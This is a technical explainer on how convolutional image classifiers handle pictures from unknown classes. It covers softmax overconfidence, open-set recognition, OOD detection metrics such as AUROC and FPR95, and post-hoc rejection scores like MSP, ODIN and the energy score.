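# How people, open-set models and standard convolutional networks handle inputs from unknown classes

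## What it means for an input to lie outside a classifier's classes

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Its developers choose the list before training, and the program learns each label from example pictures. In use, it also receives pictures of things that are not on the list.

CIFAR-10, a dataset by Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton, holds 60,000 small colour pictures in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. A classifier trained on these classes will label a picture of a fox as one of the ten, quite possibly "dog" or "cat", because it cannot output anything else.

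The ten classes are the classifier's known classes. Fox is an unknown class, meaning one that is absent from the list of labels and appears only in testing or use. Both terms are relative to a particular classifier. CIFAR-100, a sister dataset with a hundred classes, includes foxes, so fox is a known class for a classifier trained on it. A standard classifier must always answer with one of its known classes, while an open-set model can also reject the picture. A person may also notice that the fox does not belong, but only if they know which classes are on the list.

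### From pixels to ten probabilities

The standard classifiers in this field are mostly convolutional networks. Such a network receives a CIFAR-10 picture as 3,072 numbers, with a red, a green and a blue value for each of its 32 by 32 pixels. *CNN Explainer* (Wang, Turko and colleagues, 2020), a teaching tool for beginners, describes how the network slides small grids of weights, called kernels, across the picture. At each position it multiplies the weights by the values underneath and adds up the products, plus a constant, so that each kernel yields a map of where its pattern occurs. Activation functions then alter the maps (a common one, ReLU, sets every negative value to zero), pooling layers shrink them, and further kernels process the result. Early layers respond to simple things like edges, and later ones to more complicated patterns such as car headlights.

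By the last layer, the picture has become a list of numbers called features. For each class, this layer computes a weighted sum of the features, called the class's logit. The softmax function turns the ten logits into ten probabilities that sum to one. The network picks the class with the largest probability, and that probability is the softmax confidence.

A network with ten classes, including dog but not fox, processes an image of a fox exactly as it does an image of a dog. It has no eleventh output for "none of these", and its ten probabilities must sum to one, so it has to divide all the probability among ten wrong classes.

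The fox's features may or may not look unusual, because the network is trained only to separate the known classes from each other. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks) and then showed it dogs. The network could tell cats from trucks without learning features that distinguish cats from dogs, and its features for cats and dogs overlapped heavily. A detector that measured how far a picture's features lay from those of the training pictures did barely better than guessing (an AUROC of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance).

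### New classes and new conditions

A picture can differ from a classifier's training pictures because it shows a new class, such as a fox when the classifier has no fox class. It can also show a known class in an unfamiliar way. A dog may be blurred, photographed with a different camera or drawn as a cartoon, but "dog" is still the right answer. Researchers call the arrival of new classes semantic shift and a change in how pictures of known classes look covariate shift.

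Researchers also use "out-of-distribution" (OOD) for both unknown classes and known classes under new conditions. The phrase means only that an input comes from a different source than the training data, and papers interpret this differently. The title of *LAION-C* (2025) describes it as an out-of-distribution benchmark, and it consists of distorted pictures of known classes. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, the most widely used kind of test suite for OOD detectors, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) treat a blurry dog as in-distribution because a classifier should still recognise it as a dog. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) found that some studies treat every known class under new conditions as in-distribution, while others treat every one as out. It also describes a compromise by Averly and Chao, in which the answer depends on what the particular model predicts for the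 picture. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) similarly distinguishes between definitions based on data source, new classes and the model's prediction. In November 2026, *Position* (2026) was still citing calls to stop treating "out-of-distribution" as a single phenomenon.

Zhang and colleagues noticed that earlier papers lacked a formal definition of "out-of-distribution" and supplied one. Roughly, a source of pictures and labels is out-of-distribution if nearly all of what it produces falls where the training source produces essentially nothing. A car is outside an animal dataset because a car with the label "car" has zero probability there. Read strictly, the definition would also put outside a set of dogs blurrier than any dog in training, but Zhang and colleagues count those as inside. The definition is therefore of limited help, and in practice the label determines whether an input counts as outside.

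The mainstream view is that the core of the task is detecting new classes. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a 2021 survey of the field by Yang, Zhou and colleagues, takes this view but allows exceptions. In high-risk work such as medical image classification, a developer may want the model to refuse anything that departs from its training data, including familiar conditions in unfamiliar-looking scans. Anyone judging a detector therefore first needs to know whether it is supposed to reject only new classes or also unfamiliar-looking examples of known ones, such as a blurred photo of a dog.

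### Near and far unknowns

Unknown classes also differ in how closely they resemble known ones. Oza and Patel (2019), in *Deep CNN-based Multi-task Learning for Open-Set Recognition*, illustrate this with a classifier of cats, dogs and horses. Lions, zebras and cows are near unknowns, while bridges and bedrooms, which are not animals, are far unknowns.

Near unknowns are usually much harder to detect. In 2021 Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compared published results for models that had learned CIFAR-100. When the unknown pictures were house numbers from street photographs, several methods had reached an AUROC close to 99%. When they were the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the best result was around 85%. (A large network with extensive pre-training then brought this to 96%.)

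Part of the gap comes from how the pictures look rather than from their classes. According to *COOkeD* (2025), near unknowns differ from the known pictures only in class, whereas far unknowns also look considerably different. A detector can therefore do well on far unknowns such as house numbers by picking up on the style of the photograph, which will not help it detect a near unknown such as a fox.

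There is no agreed line between near and far unknowns. For the CIFAR datasets, Zhang and colleagues sort by content: pictures of specific objects are near, while digits, textures and scenery are far. They found this hard to apply to ImageNet, whose thousand classes are so varied, so they sorted its test sets by how badly existing detectors did on them. That is a reasonable way to label difficulty, but it makes near unknowns harder by definition. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) instead measures distances between datasets with CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions, and uses them to sort the datasets into near, mid and far. For CIFAR-10, this moves house numbers from far to mid.

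The distinction between near and far unknowns does seem to match a real difference inside networks. In *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Park, Jung and colleagues (2026) measured how sharply a network's loss (the quantity that training minimises) curves when its weights change slightly. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, the largest curvature was 6.1 times as high on near unknowns as on known classes, and 16.9 times as high on far unknowns.

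For someone choosing a detector, the classes in a test matter more than the test's label. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) tests CIFAR-10 models on CIFAR-100 pictures, but keeps only 50 of the 100 classes, mostly things like flowers, fruit and household items. It aims to avoid overlap with CIFAR-10 classes such as "dog" and "cat", and gives fox and bear as examples of that overlap. This makes it less of a near test than the dataset names suggest. The selection is reasonable if the aim is a clean separation between known and unknown classes, but the resulting scores are little evidence of how a detector would handle animals such as foxes.

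### Open-set recognition and OOD detection

Two research fields study how to reject inputs from unknown classes. In open-set recognition, a model must classify inputs from known classes correctly and reject the rest. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, in the narrow sense, only requires deciding whether an input comes from outside the known classes.

Roady, Hayes and colleagues (2020), in *Are open set classification methods effective on large-scale datasets?*, write the open-set task as a rule. With $K$ known classes, logits or probabilities $F(X)$ for a picture $X$, an acceptance score $S(X)$ and a threshold $\delta$, the answer is

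$$\hat{y} = \begin{cases} \arg\max_k F_k(X) & \text{if } S(X) \ge \delta \\ K+1 & \text{if } S(X) < \delta \end{cases}$$

where $K+1$ stands for "reject". For the CIFAR-10 classifier, that is the missing eleventh answer. An OOD detector needs only the comparison of $S(X)$ with $\delta$.

In image classification, open-set recognition and out-of-distribution (OOD) detection are nearly the same task, because an OOD detector is normally added to a classifier that somebody wants to use. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), which introduced an early detector called ODIN, classifies every accepted picture by running it through the unchanged network. Yang and colleagues consider the two tasks the same problem with different testing habits. Open-set researchers usually split one dataset, for example by training on six of the ten handwritten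 digits and holding back the other four as unknowns. OOD researchers usually train on one dataset and take unknowns from others. Open-set researchers also discourage the use of extra data in training.

Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, tried methods from each field on the other's tests and found that methods that did well on one field's tests tended to do well on the other's. They still disagree that the fields share one problem, and propose that open-set recognition deals with new classes and OOD detection with changed conditions. The way the fields run their tests gives this proposal some support, since images from a different dataset tend to differ in appearance as well as class.

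A model must still name the known classes correctly, so its results need to include accuracy on those classes as well as a rejection score. A detector could reject every fox while the classifier it is paired with confuses cats with dogs, and the rejection score alone would not measure that confusion.

### Detection rate, false alarm rate and AUROC

A detector computes a detection score for each picture, here a number that rises as the picture becomes less familiar. It rejects every picture whose score reaches a threshold. Here is an invented test with five pictures from known CIFAR-10 classes and five from unknown ones, in order of score:

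| Picture | Class | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Frog | known | 0.05 |
| Ship | known | 0.10 |
| Truck | known | 0.20 |
| Fox | unknown | 0.25 |
| Horse | known | 0.30 |
| Pickup truck | unknown | 0.40 |
| Bear | unknown | 0.55 |
| Cat | known | 0.60 |
| Apple | unknown | 0.80 |
| House number | unknown | 0.90 |

With a threshold of 0.50, the detector rejects the bear, the cat, the apple and the house number. The detection rate is the share of unknown pictures that it rejects, here three out of five, or 60%. The false alarm rate is the share of known pictures that it rejects, here only the cat, or 20%. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 makes it reject all five unknown pictures but also the horse, which doubles the false alarm rate to 40%.

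The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not require a threshold. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, which set the pattern for testing these detectors, explain it as the chance that a random member of one group scores higher than a random member of the other. Five unknown and five known pictures make 25 pairs, and the unknown picture scores higher in 21 of them. In the other four, the fox scores below the horse and the cat, and the pickup truck and the bear each score below the cat. The AUROC is therefore 21/25, or 84%. Guessing would give 50% and a perfect ranking 100%.

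Most papers report true and false positive rates instead of detection and false alarm rates, and they do not agree on which group is "positive". Zhang and colleagues count unknown pictures as positive. Yang and colleagues count the known ones, as do Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective*. (Jingkang Yang, Yixuan Li and Ziwei Liu are authors of both the survey and *OpenOOD v1.5*, so even the same people have used both conventions.) The terms translate like this:

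| | Unknown is positive | Known is positive |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | true positive rate | 1 − false positive rate |
| False alarm rate | false positive rate | 1 − true positive rate |

The AUROC is the same whether known or unknown pictures count as positive, as Hendrycks and Gimpel show. The popular measure "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate", or FPR95, changes here even though the detector and the pictures stay the same. With only five pictures in each group, reaching 95% means classifying all five positives correctly. If unknown pictures are positive, the detector must reject all five, and it also rejects 40% of the known pictures, so FPR95 is 40%. If known pictures are positive, the detector must accept all five, which takes a threshold just above the cat's 0.60. It then also accepts the fox, the pickup truck and the bear, so FPR95 is 60%.

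### Three questions for a person

A comparison between people and models depends on what the experimenter asks people to decide. The experimenter can ask what the object is, whether it belongs to one of the classifier's classes, or whether the classifier's label can be trusted, and a person can get one of these right and another wrong.

*LAION-C* tested 19 people on recognizing objects in distorted pictures. They saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to click on one of 16 class icons. Every picture belonged to one of the 16 classes, so the experiment measured recognition under bad conditions and did not test whether people notice a new class. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) gave participants ten class buttons and an eleventh marked "Cannot tell", to separate real recognition from lucky guesses. That button suits a picture too degraded to make out, but not a sharp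 photograph of a fox, which people can identify even though it belongs to none of the ten classes.

Asking a person whether an object belongs to one of the listed classes comes closest to what an open-set model decides. Fort and colleagues tested themselves this way, sorting a mixture of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 pictures by whether each belonged to one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. This requires knowing what each class covers as well as seeing the picture clearly. Krizhevsky specifies that "truck" covers only big trucks and that neither "truck" nor "automobile" includes pickups, so someone who correctly identifies a pickup truck may still wrongly accept it as a known class.

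Whether to trust a classifier's label is a broader question still. A standard classifier always mislabels a picture from an unknown class, but it can also mislabel one from a known class, for instance by calling a dog a cat. Hendrycks and Gimpel treat detecting such mistakes and detecting unfamiliar inputs as separate problems. Zhu and colleagues argue that users need the system to reject a picture whenever the label is wrong, whatever the reason, and to accept a blurred picture of a dog if the network still labels it correctly.

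Which of two detectors ranks higher can depend on which inputs they are meant to keep. Zhu and colleagues compared softmax confidence with GradNorm, a detector that uses the network's gradients, on a network trained on ImageNet. Softmax confidence had an FPR95 27.54% worse than GradNorm's when the detectors were meant to keep all test pictures from known classes, but 16.55% better when they were meant to keep only those the network had labelled correctly.

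## Why a standard convolutional network labels unknown inputs with confidence

When a standard network has to give a fox one of ten wrong labels, it often does so with high confidence, even though it could assign the label low confidence. This happens partly because of the arithmetic of the softmax function and partly because of what networks learn in training.

### The softmax arithmetic

If a network computes the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ for a picture, the softmax function gives class $k$ the probability

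$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

If a three-class classifier outputs the logits (5, 0, 0), the first class gets a probability of $e^5/(e^5 + 2e^0)$, which is about 148.4/150.4, or 98.7%. The logits (1, −4, −4) give the same probability, because subtracting 4 from every logit divides the numerator and denominator by $e^4$. The probability depends only on the differences between logits, so it doesn't show whether the winning class had a high logit or the other classes had very low ones.

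Softmax confidence depends on the size of the differences between the logits. The logits (2, 1, 0) give a confidence of 66.5%. Multiplying them by five gives (10, 5, 0), which keeps the classes in the same order and the logits in the same proportions but raises the confidence to 99.3%. Training sets the overall scale of the logits, so it also affects the confidence.

### What training rewards

Standard training adjusts the weights to minimise the average cross-entropy loss over all training pictures. For a picture with correct class $y$, the loss is $-\log p_y$. Once a network classifies a training picture correctly, it can always reduce the loss on that picture by scaling up its logits. For example, if the first class is correct, multiplying the logits (2, 1, 0) by five to get (10, 5, 0) reduces the loss from 0.41 to 0.007.

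Mistakes push the other way. If the second class had been correct, the same scaling would have raised the loss from 1.41 to 5.01. But a large network can end up classifying nearly all of its training pictures correctly, and then few mistakes are left to hold the scale down. (Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, also restrains it.)

The training loss is an average over pictures that all belong to known classes. Suppose two networks give identical outputs on all of these pictures, but when shown foxes, an unknown class, one answers "dog" with 99% confidence and the other with 20%. Their losses are equal, so training does not favour the less confident network. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (Du, 2025) traces overconfidence on unknown classes to this kind of training, which leaves the boundaries between classes too permissive. One of its examples is an object detector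 for road scenes that confidently labelled a helicopter as one of its known objects.

Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, doubt that adding a "none" class and training on examples of it can reliably prevent confident labels on unknown inputs in practice. A developer would first have to decide whether "none" means every other natural picture or every other possible array of pixels. A finite set of examples would then have to cover that variety, and the network would have to be much larger to learn it.

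### Confidence far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that the confidence of many networks approaches 100% as an input moves farther from the training data in almost any direction. Their theorem covers networks with fully connected, convolutional and residual layers, max or average pooling, and ReLU or leaky ReLU activations, which includes most of the standard convolutional networks in this field.

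The proof uses the fact that such networks are piecewise linear. Among inputs for which the same ReLUs pass their values on instead of setting them to zero, the whole network reduces to a single formula,

$$f(x) = Vx + a$$

where $x$ is the list of pixel values, $V$ is a matrix with one row for each class, and $a$ is a list of constants. There are only finitely many patterns of active and inactive ReLUs, so the space of inputs splits into finitely many regions, each with its own $V$ and $a$. The regions have flat sides and are convex, meaning that a straight line between two points of a region stays inside it.

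Now take an input $x$ and multiply all its values by a growing number $\alpha$. The points $\alpha x$ lie on a straight ray. Because the regions are convex, the ray cannot leave a region and later return to it, and because there are finitely many, it must at some point enter a region that it never leaves. From there on, the logit of class $k$ is

$$f_k(\alpha x) = \alpha \langle v_k, x \rangle + a_k$$

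where $v_k$ is the row of $V$ for that class. The class with the largest $\langle v_k, x \rangle$ pulls away from the others, by a margin that grows in proportion to $\alpha$. Suppose that the three values of $\langle v_k, x \rangle$ are 0.3, 0.1 and 0 and that the constants are zero. The confidence is then 39% at $\alpha = 1$, 84% at $\alpha = 10$ and 99.7% at $\alpha = 30$.

The theorem's one condition is that no region's $V$ has two identical rows. If two rows were identical, the logits of those two classes would differ by a constant throughout the region. Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine this in a normally trained network, unless its output is constant anyway. The word "almost" in the result excludes directions in which two classes tie for first place.

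Hein and colleagues also analysed radial basis function networks, whose outputs depend on the distance between an input and the training examples. Unlike standard convolutional networks, these networks give every class nearly the same probability when an input is far from all the training examples.

Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so a picture cannot be arbitrarily far away. They still tested the scaling on a CIFAR-10 network. Pictures of random noise typically had to be multiplied by 8.1 to reach 99.9% confidence, which takes most of them outside the range of valid pixel values. When they forced the values back into range, 99.9% of the noise pictures still had a confidence above 95%. Valid pictures can therefore produce extreme confidence too, though these ones look nothing like photographs.

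The theorem shows that high softmax confidence cannot in general be evidence that an input resembles the training data. But it does not cover inputs such as a photograph of a fox, whose pixel values fall in the same range as those of a dog photograph, so it cannot be used to estimate how confident a network will be about a near unknown.

### Fooling images

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) produced pictures that people could not recognise but that networks labelled with near certainty. They used two networks that were standard at the time, LeNet, trained on MNIST's handwritten digits, and AlexNet, trained on ImageNet.

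The main method was an evolutionary algorithm. It kept the best picture so far for each class, altered a randomly chosen one, and ran the network on the result. If the network gave the new picture a higher confidence for some class than that class's current best, the new picture replaced it.

Nguyen and colleagues ran the algorithm with two ways of encoding a picture. In the first, it started from random noise and changed pixels independently, which left the pictures looking like television static. In the second, a small network computed each pixel's colour from its position, which tends to produce symmetrical or repeating patterns. People had previously used the same technique to evolve pictures of recognisable objects.

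Within 50 generations, each run had produced unrecognisable pictures that the digit network labelled as every digit with at least 99.99% confidence. Static worked less well on ImageNet, where the median confidence was 21.59% after 20,000 generations, although 45 of the thousand classes reached 99%. With patterns, the median was 88.11% after 5,000 generations. A third method, gradient ascent, repeatedly changes all the pixels to raise the probability of a chosen class, and it also reached 99.99% on ImageNet.

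The patterns often contained a feature typical of the class. A "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, and a "remote control" had a grid of buttons. Many patterns repeated one such feature, and when Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the copies, the network's confidence often fell slightly. This suggests that the network added up local evidence and made little use of the layout of the whole object.

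Their explanation is that a classifier only learns to divide the space of pictures among its classes. The region it assigns to "baseball" can be much larger than the part real baseballs occupy, so a picture deep inside that region can get high confidence while being far from any baseball. In *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, Bendale and Boult also point to the softmax function. Many fooling images had very low activations for classes other than the target, and lowering the other classes' logits, as in (1, −4, −4), raises the target's probability just as raising the target's own logit does.

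Nguyen and colleagues also tried a version of the "none" class. They added the fooling images to the training data as an extra class, retrained the network and evolved new images to fool it. For MNIST, 15 rounds did not help. For ImageNet, one round cut the median confidence for the evolved images from 88.1% to 11.7%, probably because the evolved patterns are easier to distinguish from photographs than from digits.

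These experiments are now mainly of historical interest. AlexNet misclassified 42.6% of ImageNet test pictures, and its successors are far more accurate. More importantly, the algorithm searched specifically for pictures that the network would label with high confidence. The experiments show that such pictures exist and are easy to find, but they are poor evidence of how confident a network will be about an ordinary photograph of an unknown object, because ordinary photographs are not selected for high confidence.

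### The familiarity hypothesis

For ordinary photographs, the more useful explanation is based on the features in the network's last layers. In *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, Dietterich and Guyer (2022) propose that a standard network's outputs distinguish unknown objects from known ones mostly because familiar features are missing, and hardly at all because the network has detected something new.

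Most features respond to some pattern, such as fur or a wheel, and stay near zero otherwise. An unknown object tends to activate fewer of the features that add to any known class's logit, so its largest logit is usually lower than a known object's. The network needs no feature specific to the unknown object for this to happen, and it had no pictures from which to learn one.

This also suggests why confidence often remains high. If an unknown object activates every feature at half the usual strength, the logits also halve, ignoring the constants. If they fall from (4, −2, −2) to (2, −1, −1), the confidence falls only from 99.5% to 90.9%, and a user who sees "91%" is unlikely to take it as a warning.

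Dietterich and Guyer trained a network on six CIFAR-10 classes and tested it on all ten. On average, pictures from the known classes activated about ten features above a given level, while pictures from the other four classes activated only about six features.

In a second experiment, Dietterich and Guyer tested whether the missing features belonged to the object or to its background. They trained a network on pictures of eight classes from the PASCAL VOC dataset, including birds, dogs and trains. The dataset comes with outlines of the objects, which let them blur only the object in each picture and note which features changed. A feature that weakens when the dog is blurred must depend at least partly on the dog.

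They next looked at 857 pictures from seven unknown classes, such as cats and buses, and measured for each one how far each kind of feature pulled the winning class's logit below its average for known objects. In the picture with the lowest top logit, object features that normally count in favour of the class lowered it by 6.2, and everything else together lowered it by about 1.3. Object features that count against the class, which one would expect to become active if the network were detecting novelty, accounted for only 0.13. Across all the pictures, the object features in favour of the class explained virtually all the variation in the score.

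Dietterich and Guyer also derived three predictions and tested them:

- The largest logit should detect unknown classes better than a measure of how far a picture's features lie from the average features of each known class, because that measure also counts features that are irrelevant to the class. On CIFAR-10 the AUROCs were 88.3% and 59.7%.
- Hiding a known object should make it look unknown. When they blurred the known objects in the PASCAL pictures, the AUROC fell from 67.1% to 54.0%, close to guessing.
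- Training on additional classes should help, because it gives the network more informative features. Adding 80 further CIFAR-100 classes to a network with ten known ones raised the AUROC from 75.7% to 88.6%.

The blurring experiment is the strongest support because it could have turned out the other way. The third prediction is less telling because many accounts of how networks learn suggest that more varied training data helps. All of this concerns the average unknown picture, and the PASCAL network separated known from unknown classes rather poorly to begin with.

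The hypothesis implies that a detector built on familiarity will raise false alarms when something blocks the view of a known object. It will also miss an unknown object next to a known one, because the known object supplies all the familiar features. For such scenes, Dietterich and Guyer suggest locating each object first and scoring it separately. They also expect that an attacker could easily hide an unknown object by altering the picture to raise one logit.

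Near unknowns are a problem for the same reason. A fox has fur, pointed ears and a muzzle, so it has most of the features that count towards "dog". In the PASCAL experiment, the unknown pictures that the detector scored as least novel activated the winning class's features more strongly than the average known picture. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls this the "familiarity trap", in which the new classes that a network confuses with known ones at high confidence tend to be those that closely resemble them.

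### Rangoli and microscope images

Unknown classes that look nothing like the known ones can produce a different pattern of errors. In *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026) tested two networks trained on ImageNet, ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2, on 100 pictures of rangoli, a South Asian decorative art form with geometric and floral patterns, and 100 microscopy pictures. Neither rangoli nor microscopy is an ImageNet class.

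People can easily see that the rangoli pictures belong together, but the networks gave them many unrelated labels. ResNet-50's most common label covered 22% of the rangoli pictures and 15% of the microscope images. For MobileNetV2, the figures were 14% and 12%. The five most common labels covered 37% to 63% of the pictures, compared with 89% to 99% for cats, dogs and cars. Some of that gap may exist because Ponde and colleagues merged breeds of cat and dog and types of car into broader groups when counting.

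Ponde and colleagues also compared the networks' features, meaning the pattern of activity just before the last layer, across pictures of the same kind. The features were much less consistent for rangoli and microscopy than for cats, dogs and cars. The researchers conclude only that the features did not form a stable pattern for the category as a whole, not that the networks extracted nothing useful from these pictures.

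Because the labels are scattered, a user cannot learn a simple rule, such as checking for rangoli whenever the network outputs "doormat". Other networks fail more uniformly, like the skin classifier that labelled every face a vascular lesion. Ponde and colleagues report labels but not confidence values, so their experiment does not show whether the networks were confident about these pictures. The experiment is also small, with two networks and 100 pictures of each kind.

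### Why calibration does not solve the problem

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. It should be right on 80% of the pictures it labels with 80% confidence. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that networks of the time were less well calibrated than earlier ones, even though they made fewer errors, and that a simple correction called temperature scaling often worked best.

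Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one number, $T$, before the softmax function:

$$\text{confidence} = \max_k \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

To choose $T$, the developer runs the trained network on a set of labelled pictures and picks the value that minimises the cross-entropy loss, as *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (2022) describes. A $T$ above 1 lowers the confidence. For example, dividing the logits (10, 5, 0) by $T = 5$ gives (2, 1, 0), which lowers the confidence in the top class from 99.3% to 66.5%. The label stays the same because dividing all the logits by the same positive number does not change which one is largest.

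Calibration uses labelled pictures from known classes, so it holds only for those classes. Suppose a well-calibrated network labels 1,000 known pictures with 90% confidence and gets 900 right. If it also labels 500 pictures of foxes, an unknown class, with 90% confidence, its accuracy falls to 900 out of 1,500, or 60%. The fall comes entirely from the change in the mixture of pictures, and a developer usually does not know in advance how many unknown ones there will be.

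If a network has ten classes and none of them is fox, any label it gives a fox is wrong, so a calibrated confidence would be zero. Softmax cannot produce that value, because the ten probabilities sum to one and the largest must be at least 10%.

As Hein and colleagues point out, the theorem about distant inputs also holds with temperature scaling. The margin between the top logit and the others grows without limit along the ray, so if it is divided by a fixed $T$, the input only has to be further away to reach the same confidence.

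### Confidence still carries some information

None of this makes softmax confidence useless. A detector only needs unknown pictures to have *lower* confidence than known ones, and on average they usually do. Hein and colleagues measured this for ordinary networks before trying their own remedy:

| Training data | Test pictures | Average confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | MNIST digits (known) | 99.1% | – |
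| MNIST digits | handwritten letters | 82.1% | 88.3% |
| MNIST digits | grey CIFAR-10 photographs | 49.2% | 99.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 (known) | 94.9% | – |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 76.4% | 85.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | house numbers | 80.0% | 85.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | smoothed noise | 82.5% | 82.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | noise altered to raise confidence | 100.0% | 3.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 (known) | 75.1% | – |
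| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 56.0% | 71.8% |

The digit network was less confident about letters than about digits, and much less confident about photographs, as one would hope. The CIFAR-10 network was more confident about house numbers and smoothed noise than about CIFAR-100 pictures, even though the pictures resemble its training data more. When Hein and colleagues altered the noise to raise confidence, the ranking reversed almost completely.

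Confidence scores also can't be compared directly between networks. The network trained on CIFAR-10 had an average confidence of 76.4% on CIFAR-100 pictures, although its labels for them were nearly always wrong. The network trained on the CIFAR-100 classes averaged 75.1% on the same kind of pictures. A rule such as "trust anything above 75%" therefore cannot carry over from one network to another.

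Standard networks label inputs from unknown classes with high confidence often enough to be dangerous, but not every time. Shafaei and colleagues write that an ImageNet network will give a high probability to some arbitrary label when shown a natural image of an unknown class. In Bendale and Boult's examples, by contrast, the network labelled a picture of rocks "baseball" with only 15% confidence and an unknown fish "hammerhead shark" with 25%. The averages in the table lie between these two accounts.

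How useful the remaining difference in confidence is depends on the task. Dietterich and Guyer used the softmax confidence of an ImageNet network to obtain AUROCs of 78.5% and 71.8% on an easier and a harder set of a thousand unknown classes, well above chance. But when Hein and colleagues set the CIFAR-10 network's threshold to accept 95% of the known pictures, it also accepted 71.5% of the CIFAR-100 pictures.

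## Adding a rejection rule to a trained network

A developer who already has a trained classifier can add a rejection rule without changing any of its weights. Researchers call such rules post-hoc methods. They cost little to try, and most of them leave the network's labels as they are. Each supplies a different acceptance score $S(X)$ to compare with the threshold. (A minus sign in front turns an acceptance score into a detection score.)

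The miss rates below are FPR95 values, with known pictures counted as positive. Each is the share of unknown pictures that a detector accepts when it wrongly rejects 5% of known ones. A developer still has to choose a threshold for actual use.

### Softmax confidence

The simplest score is softmax confidence itself, also known as maximum softmax probability (MSP):

$$S(X) = \max_k p_k$$

In 2016, Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed using a network's highest softmax probability to detect inputs from unknown classes, and later papers use this method as a baseline. It needs no extra training images or tuning, and it adds almost no computation.

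Softmax confidence is low for many pictures from unknown classes, but also for pictures from known classes that are hard to classify. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, measured this on 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet with different methods. Softmax confidence separated correctly classified known pictures from misclassified ones with an AUROC of 84.8%. It separated unknown pictures from correctly classified known ones with an AUROC of 90.7%, but from misclassified known ones with an AUROC of only 67.7%.

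This helps if the system should reject every wrong label, as Zhu and colleagues recommend, but it causes false alarms if the system should detect only new classes. The other typical failure is giving a confident label to a picture from an unknown class.

### ODIN

In *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, Liang, Li and Srikant introduced ODIN, which keeps softmax confidence as the score but adds two steps before computing it.

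The first step divides the logits by a temperature $T$. Calibration uses the same formula, but ODIN's temperature can be as high as 1,000. This pushes all the probabilities close to $1/K$, which makes them useless as confidence values, but the small differences that remain can still rank pictures. For large $T$,

$$\max_k p_k \approx \frac{1}{K}\left(1 + \frac{z_{\max} - \bar{z}}{T}\right)$$

where $z_{\max}$ is the largest logit and $\bar{z}$ is the average of all the logits. The score now depends on how far the top logit exceeds the average, and the runner-up matters much less.

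Suppose a picture of a dog gets the logits (10, 9, 0) for dog, cat and truck, and an unknown object gets (3, 0, 0). Ordinary softmax confidence is 73.1% for the dog and 90.9% for the unknown object, so the unknown object wrongly scores higher. At temperature $T = 1000$, the values are 33.46% and 33.40%, so the dog scores slightly higher.

The second step changes the picture slightly before the network scores it:

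$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x \log S(x; T)\big)$$

Here $S(x;T)$ is the softmax confidence at temperature $T$. The gradient gives the direction in which changing each pixel value would raise this confidence, and the formula moves every pixel a small amount $\varepsilon$ in that direction. Liang and colleagues found that this can raise the confidence more for pictures from known classes than for pictures from unknown ones.

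ODIN needs a forward pass, a backward pass to get the gradient, and another forward pass. Roady and colleagues count these as three passes through the network, compared with one for softmax confidence.

In the first results, ODIN cut the miss rate from 34.7% to 4.3% for a network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on unknown pictures cropped from Tiny ImageNet (a small version of ImageNet). For each set of unknown pictures, however, Liang and colleagues chose $T$ and $\varepsilon$ using 1,000 pictures from that same set. They reported that the choice of tuning pictures seemed unimportant, but a developer usually has no sample of the unknown pictures to come.

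Later tests have been less favourable to ODIN. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Counterfactual Distance*, Stoica, Leofante and Lomuscio (2025) ran it on CIFAR-10 networks with four sets of far unknowns. Its average miss rate was 58.5%, compared with 31.5% for plain softmax confidence. On CIFAR-100 the two were almost level, with ODIN at 56.2% and softmax confidence at 57.0%. A developer would therefore need to test ODIN on their own network to know whether it justifies the extra computation.

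### The energy score

Softmax gives the logits (5, 0, 0) and (1, −4, −4) the same confidence, 98.7%. According to *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), scores based on softmax probabilities compress the size of the logits and so lose information.

The energy score keeps the overall level:

$$S(X) = \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}$$

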